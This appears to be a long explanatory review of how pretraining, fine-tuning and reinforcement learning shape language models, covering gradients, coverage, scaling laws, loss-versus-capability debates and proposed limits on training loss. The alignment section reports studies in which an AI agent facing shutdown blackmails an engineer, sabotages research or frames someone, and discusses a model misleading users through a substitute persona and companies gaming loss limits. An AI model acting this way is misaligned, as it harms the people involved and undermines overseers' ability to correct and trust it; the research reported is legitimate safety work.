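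Early exposure worked better than late exposure on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. It lowered the rate of risky choices by about 4 percentage points more in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points more in models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. But late exposure worked at least as well for resisting attempts to extract harmful answers.

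The most direct support for persona selection comes from a check in which Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the character's principles. The model with early exposure still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model that had never read the comments didn't cite it at all. The assistant could therefore only have learned this behavior in pretraining. But the improvement on dilemmas depended on fine-tuning conversations that matched the character. They conclude that post-training can't install values that were not learned in pretraining, which is a stronger claim than a test of one fairly brief form of fine-tuning can support.

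Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a motive learned from documents can be easy to override. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, either by a charter of fair rules or for profit, by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about either charter-following or profit-seeking AIs, and then on 8,192 assignments where both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had been trained on the profit documents.

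The researchers then changed 164 of the practice assignments, or 2%, so that they favoured profit over the charter. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The persona selection view makes this reversal less surprising. Assignments that fit both motives are no evidence for either, so the 164 exceptions were the only practice examples that showed which motive the character had. The view has a harder time explaining why the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. If a single character governed both its words and its choices, the exceptions should have changed both.

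### What would tell the positions apart?

If the network itself had a lasting aim, that aim should appear across many unrelated characters and bias predictions towards certain outcomes, making the predictions less accurate. The coin-flip test was a small check for this, and the base model showed no such bias. But the test covered only tasks that the finished Assistant liked or disliked, so it would have missed any other aim. A broader test would check for outcomes whose probability a base model overestimates whichever character is speaking.

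Researchers could test whether a model is a predictor or an imitator by having it write as a student who makes a known mistake, then probing its hidden states for the correct answer. If the correct answer is there while the model writes the wrong one, the model is doing more than following the student's reasoning. Failing to find it would be less conclusive, because the probe might have missed it.

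The crucial cases for persona selection are those in which post-training rewards something no familiar character would do. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could create goals outside any character, though they had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also show how the same answer could have two causes. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The substitute would be answering honestly, but the system as a whole would still mislead the user, and examining the honesty of either the usual character or the substitute would not reveal this.

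## How much does later training change?

Fine-tuning uses the same loss and backward pass as pretraining and changes only the text. When that text pairs questions with good answers, developers usually count only the losses on the answers, because the user will supply the question.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of predicting a correct text, and a program or another model scores them. In mathematics, the score is often 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Backpropagation then works as before, except that it starts from the tokens the model sampled and multiplies each token's gradient by a number that depends on the score.

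### Two gradients side by side

Write ∇ ln p for the gradient of a token's log-probability, given everything before it. An update moves the parameters in these directions:

fine-tuning: Σ ∇ ln p(token in the chosen text)

reinforcement learning: A × Σ ∇ ln p(token the model sampled)

The number A is the advantage, which measures how well an answer scored compared with the model's other answers to the same question. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers, and

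A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of eight answers is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. The right answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one has −0.38. For the drinks example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, the slopes of the loss at the logits are then:

| Case | tea | coffee | water | soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training text continues with "coffee" | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
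| The model samples "coffee" in the right answer | 1.59 | −2.12 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| The model samples "coffee" in a wrong answer | −0.23 | 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

An update moves against these slopes, so it makes "coffee" more likely in the first two cases and less likely in the third. Every token of an answer has the same advantage, so when a right answer includes a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too.

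Wu and colleagues describe cross-entropy in terms of rewards. They treat each token as a separate attempt, and the reward for the token in the text is 1/p, where p is the model's probability for it. If the text continues with "soup" and the model gives that token a probability of 1/20, it would sample "soup" once in 20 attempts on average and receive a reward of 20 each time it did, so the larger reward offsets the rarity.

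An ordinary reward of 1 doesn't compensate for rarity. Suppose only one answer is right and the model gives it a probability P. The average score is then P, and before any rescaling its gradient is

∇P = P × ∇ ln P

The average update from reinforcement learning is P times the gradient from fine-tuning on the right answer. If P is one in a million, the update is a million times smaller.

### Coverage

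Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen only answers that the model sometimes produces. Suppose a model solves one problem in 1 of 100 attempts and another in 1 of 1,000,000. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^k, so 1,000 attempts at each give:

| Success rate | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

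On the easier problem, training has about ten right answers to reinforce, and each update makes further successes more common. On the harder one, it almost certainly has none. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out what GRPO does in that case. If every answer scores 0, the group average is also 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. (A program that learns Go by playing itself avoids this problem, because one side wins every game.)

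*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that methods of this kind make no progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answers. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a real model could always produce a correct answer eventually, and the practical limit is how many attempts its developers can run.

### How a lower loss can hide worse coverage

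The average loss is nearly the same on those two problems. If each has a single right answer of 1,000 tokens, the total losses on the two answers differ by ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which is only 0.009 nats per token. Yet whether reinforcement learning can start depends on that difference.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that captures such failures. For responses drawn from the distribution of the training text,

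Cov_N = the chance that (true probability) / (model's probability) is at least N

A lower value is better. If developers draw about N answers and keep the best, the expected shortfall in score is roughly proportional to Cov_N, measured against a distribution of good answers. The KL divergence, which is the part of the loss that training can reduce, is the average logarithm of the same ratio. An average can hide a small group of very bad cases, as in these two invented models:

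| Model | KL divergence per response | Cov_1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every response one-twentieth of its true probability | 3.0 nats | 0% |
| Gives 90% of responses their true probability and the rest a millionth of it | 1.4 nats | 10% |

The second model has the lower loss, but it gives almost no probability to a tenth of the responses. Chen and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, where the KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of whether at least one of N answers would be right.

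The loss can also make a model look far worse than it is. Something that occurs in one text out of 10,000 is absent from about 90% of samples of 1,000 texts. A model that copies the frequencies in a sample without it gives it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss infinite even though the model fails to cover only one text in 10,000.

Despite these mismatches, Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training favours good coverage. A model that gives a training response only a thousandth of its true probability has an extra loss of 6.9 nats on that response. If this happened on many responses, the model's training loss would exceed the true distribution's, so it could not be the model with the lowest loss. The guarantee improves with more data and, in some simple models, hardly depends on response length, whereas the KL divergence of a whole response can grow in proportion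 to its length.

The theorem applies to the model with the lowest possible training loss and assumes that some setting of the parameters matches the true distribution. In a simplified linear model, plain stochastic gradient descent can give worse coverage on longer responses, and rescaling each batch's gradient fixes this. The training text must also contain good answers. If they are rare, even a model that covers the text perfectly will need many attempts to produce one.

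### New abilities or sharper ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. They tested open models on mathematics, code and questions about images before and after this training, and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

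The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

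Later training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues checked 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved and found valid reasoning for 24, so the base models' successes were not just lucky guesses. They also claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, but the evidence for that is weaker. They measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers on only two competition problems.

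Distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k even at large k. We would expect this from the two gradients, because fine-tuning gives full weight to a good answer even if the model being trained would almost never have written it.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues on a small scale. It examines 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short training came from formatting answers correctly. However, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient grading, so longer training also improved the reasoning. This increase doesn't show whether any of the newly solved problems had been out of reach. Cai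 and colleagues cite an earlier study in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that sharpening can itself create abilities. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes the whole chain only 0.24% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the chain 17% of the time. The researchers trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems that the original models never solved in 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. The training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at single operations they had already mastered.

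Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A model that fails all of 128 attempts probably has a success rate below about 2.3%, but the rate may not be zero. The model in the five-step example, with a success rate of 0.24%, would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. Yue and colleagues would count the five-step chain as something the base model can already do, given enough attempts. But for a user who asks only once, the improvement from 0.24% to 17% is much the same as a new ability.

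It is hard to know what a base model has already been trained on when its pretraining data comes from the real world. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, therefore trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and an answer counted as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems in this range but never pass@128. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided that the reinforcement learning used training problems just beyond the pretraining range, with 11 to 14 operations. The base model could already solve some of these, so there were correct solutions to reward.

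The same study tested how much pretraining data a model needs from a new setting, such as a story that uses the same arithmetic but is about a different subject. When simple examples from the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. With 1%, the transfer succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. These results make the two sides look compatible, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities mostly used tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

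Whether a model can combine skills seems to depend on what it practises. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on separate mathematical skills but did not reliably combine them. Their accuracy did not improve on problems that mixed greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of joined problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on the Countdown number puzzle could solve puzzles with more numbers and puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. Wang and colleagues' models could solve chains of steps after practising only single steps, perhaps because each chain repeated one kind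 of operation.

Cai and colleagues combined the two gradients in three rounds, each time fine-tuning a model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems and then using reinforcement learning. The model had needed little more than 32 attempts to solve ten of these problems, and the other ten were just beyond what it could solve in 256. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also changed which problems the models practised on, so the teacher's solutions may not explain the whole gain. But the result fits the idea that a little text prediction can make right answers common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

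### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Later training can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning mainly changes relatively small parts of the network and causes less forgetting than fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can do more damage the longer a model has been pretrained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions, starting from copies saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

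The saved copies came from a single run, so they also differed in their learning rates. Springer and colleagues removed that difference by training models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each on its own full learning-rate schedule. They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

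Suppose extra pretraining lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.45, but fine-tuning then raises it by 0.12 instead of 0.05. The loss after fine-tuning is 2.57 with the extra pretraining and 2.55 without it. A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the increase but also limits how much the model can learn from the new examples.

Springer and colleagues did not find the problem in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 430 for the larger model and about 40 for the largest K2-Horizon model. If the problem depends on this ratio, it mainly affects small models with very long training runs.

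### How far alignment training reaches

Developers also use later training to shape how a model behaves, and there the main difficulty is getting the change to carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent that is about to be shut down finds information it could use to blackmail an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different sets of conversations:

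| Additional training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also explains the values behind its choice | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test much less than the other examples did, yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

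A good result on the test was not enough to show that the model had improved generally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on dilemmas similar to those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in post-training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, so in an unfamiliar role as an agent, the model fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the persona selection view. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

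In Anthropic's smaller models, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI found little lasting effect on agents in a similar experiment, but its reinforcement learning taught mathematics and code. Because the training differed, the two results don't settle whether the benefits would survive a long run of training aimed only at ability.

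What a model learns from fine-tuning can also depend on the documents it was trained on just before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The two models learned different values.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives a less encouraging overall assessment from Anthropic's interpretability team: alignment training often generalises poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgement of people who investigate Claude's misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems, rather than the result of a single experiment. It is compatible with the May findings, in which the effects of some training sets carried over to new situations and those of others barely did.

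Developers can make progress on failures they know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents had a score to improve, which they would not have for misbehaviour that appears only in situations nobody has thought to test.

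## What does a loss figure say about a model's abilities?

Developers have to choose a model's size and the amount of training text before they can test the finished model. Held-out loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, so developers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. It is harder to predict what the large model will be able to do.

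### Scaling laws

The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Researchers find the five constants by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting the formula to their losses.

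Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, did this with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They got E = 1.35, A = 205, a = 0.283, B = 16,597 and b = 0.435, which gives these losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.672 | 0.685 | 2.71 |
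| 1.2 billion | 12 billion | 0.553 | 0.685 | 2.59 |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.672 | 0.507 | 2.53 |
| 6 billion | 120 billion | 0.350 | 0.252 | 1.95 |

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 0.12, and doubling the text lowers it by 0.18. Multiplying both by ten takes 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss by about 0.76. Another hundredfold increase would lower it by only 0.33. (Both of these larger models are outside the range that the researchers tested.)

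If training could find a model that matched the true distribution of text, E would be the entropy of the text. But E is estimated by extending a curve far beyond the data, and Qin and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for it runs from 1.0 to 1.6. The loss of the model in the first row could therefore be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.7 nats above E. E also depends on the set-up. Scheibner found that loss keeps falling as a model sees more context, so E should be lower with a longer context.

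A team led by Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, published the best-known early scaling laws in 2020, and a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann revised them in 2022. Given ten times as much computation, Kaplan's team would have made the model about 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team would have multiplied each by about 3.2, keeping roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. Many developers now use far more text per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it is trained. Olmo 3 32B, for example, had about 170 tokens per parameter.

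Both teams assumed that developers could always get more fresh text. Qin and colleagues drop that assumption by counting repeated text at a discount. If a model reads its whole training text r extra times, those passes are worth

R × (1 − e^(−r/R))

passes over fresh text. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, their fitted constants make R about 4. Four extra passes are then worth about 2.5 fresh ones and lower the loss from 2.71 to 2.42. The same amount of fresh text would lower it to 2.36. No number of repeats is ever worth more than four fresh passes, and this ceiling is lower for larger models and for models with more text per parameter.

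To test how well the formula extrapolates, the researchers fitted it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, which is close for such a long extrapolation. But at a loss of 2.7, an 8% error is about 0.2, which is larger than the reduction in loss from doubling either the parameters or the text.

### Smooth loss and sudden skills

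A model's loss can fall steadily while its score on a test stays near zero and then climbs quickly. The choice of metric can cause this on its own. Suppose a question has only one correct answer, n tokens long, and the model's average loss on those tokens is ℓ. The chance that it produces the whole answer is e^(−nℓ):

| Loss per answer token | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | almost 0% |
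| 0.2 | 14% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% |

To get the short answer right at least half the time, the model needs a loss below 0.069 on the answer's tokens. For the long answer, it needs a loss below 0.0069. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many reports of sudden abilities came from all-or-nothing metrics like this one. Qin and colleagues faced the same problem because their models were too small to score much above chance on school mathematics or programming. They instead measured how well the models predicted the correct answers, and found that these predictions improved steadily.

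Epoch AI, a research group, builds a similar curve into its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It gives each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. A standard S-curve of this kind is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 100, 120 and 140 would score 2%, 12% and 50%. The first 20-point gain in capability adds only 10 percentage points to the score, while the second adds 38 and looks like a breakthrough.

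Some skills do appear suddenly, though. Induction heads form abruptly and can leave a bump in the loss curve. Most skills affect too few tokens to leave a visible bump. If a model learns 10,000 skills at different times, and each lowers the average loss by 0.0001 nats, the loss falls by 1 nat along a curve that looks smooth, even if the model learns each skill abruptly.

This could explain the shape of scaling laws, as Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. Suppose that models learn skills in order of how often they are useful, and that the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). After a model has learned n skills, the loss from the skills it still lacks is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, this gives the term A/N^a in the scaling law. The formula then predicts the total loss without showing which skill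 the model will learn next.

### How well the loss predicts test scores

Qin and colleagues also tested whether held-out loss predicts ability regardless of how a model reached that loss. They trained some models on each text once, some on each text many times, and others on the texts plus paraphrases of them. When they plotted each model's average accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense against its held-out loss, all three groups fell on a single curve.

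They conclude that the loss is enough to predict a model's ability. This conclusion holds for base models of up to 600 million parameters, with one architecture and trained on one source of text. It doesn't extend to performance after fine-tuning, where Han and colleagues found that a model with a slightly higher loss could do better.

Even for a base model, lower loss reliably predicts better test scores only if the test resembles the training text. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy of the model every 100 updates and compared the copies' losses with their scores. On new strings of up to 16 digits, the length used in training, copies with a lower loss tended to score better (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, copies with a higher loss tended to score slightly better (correlation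 +0.31). The copy with the best score on long strings had one of the worst losses.

This happens because an overconfident model can have a higher loss than one that makes more mistakes. Training keeps a model's confidence roughly in line with its accuracy on familiar text, so the loss ranked models well both in Qin and colleagues' experiments and on the short strings. But training had not corrected the models' confidence on the long strings.

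### OpenAI's loss curve

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures for 13 of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of held-out code from its codebase. He argued that progress in compressing text is the key to understanding progress in AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports the same three values but does not name the third model.

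These differences are larger than they look. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of 37%. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the gap between 0.91 and 0.76 adds up to 15 nats, so the newer model gives the actual passage a probability about 3.3 million times as high.

The improvement was very uneven. In an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, although it came out nearly three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

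Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the figures. Another concern is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated in open models, so this is probably not a serious problem.

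It is also hard to know how much of the possible improvement OpenAI has already made. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be nearly half of it if the irreducible loss on this code were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against the computation used in training. A plot against dates can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation.

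### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the figure leaves out reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

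| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

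The table also contains evidence that lower loss goes with greater ability. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answered without the long written reasoning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored ten points higher. o1, however, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss. Pretraining and later training both raise the index, but the loss measures only the effect of pretraining. OpenAI's post also says that reasoning in writing doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

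Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch AI's and added many internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public scores, according to the web note *Epoch AI*.

Ivanov measured how much ability improves at a fixed loss, using 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from two things, its base model's loss and its release date:

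score = constant − k × loss + 6.9 × years

Base-model loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. If two models were built on base models with the same loss, the one released a year later would score 6.9 points higher on average. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Release date stands in for everything that improved apart from the loss, so the study can't attribute the 6.9 points to reinforcement learning alone.

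Progress on loss and on capability indices has also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat then. When it began falling quickly in 2026, the indices did not jump to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A better base model would then raise scores less if it made poorer use of long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research.

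### Should companies agree to limit the loss?

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose common limits. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. Developers would commit not to cross a certain limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

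A company could get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, but it would take nearly three years at the earlier rate. Soon after the release, Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

Companies that use loss privately to plan their next model have no reason to distort it, but a limit on loss would give them one. Kaplan objects that training choices and the format of the test can change the figure. Inflating the loss is especially easy. If a model always gave 5% of its probability to a meaningless token, its loss on every real token would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. A loss of 0.68 would become 0.73, and the company could restore the original model by blocking that token. Ivanov gives a more extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim thinks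 most other metrics would be easier to game, except where a company deliberately raises its loss.

Companies would also need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token and would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for and that the post wasn't a specific proposal. For now, each company measures loss with its own code, so Kaplan compares only the slopes of the two curves.

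Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. Ivanov's estimate suggests how much progress they could still make under a limit. If his results carry over to the leading companies, which he considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller still, because the developers in his sample faced no limit. Under one, they would probably move money and researchers from pretraining to methods it didn't cover.

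Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that companies would keep finding better training methods while a limit was in force and could then advance very quickly once it ended. He would prefer to cap the computation that companies use. Kaplan wants to track general ability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.
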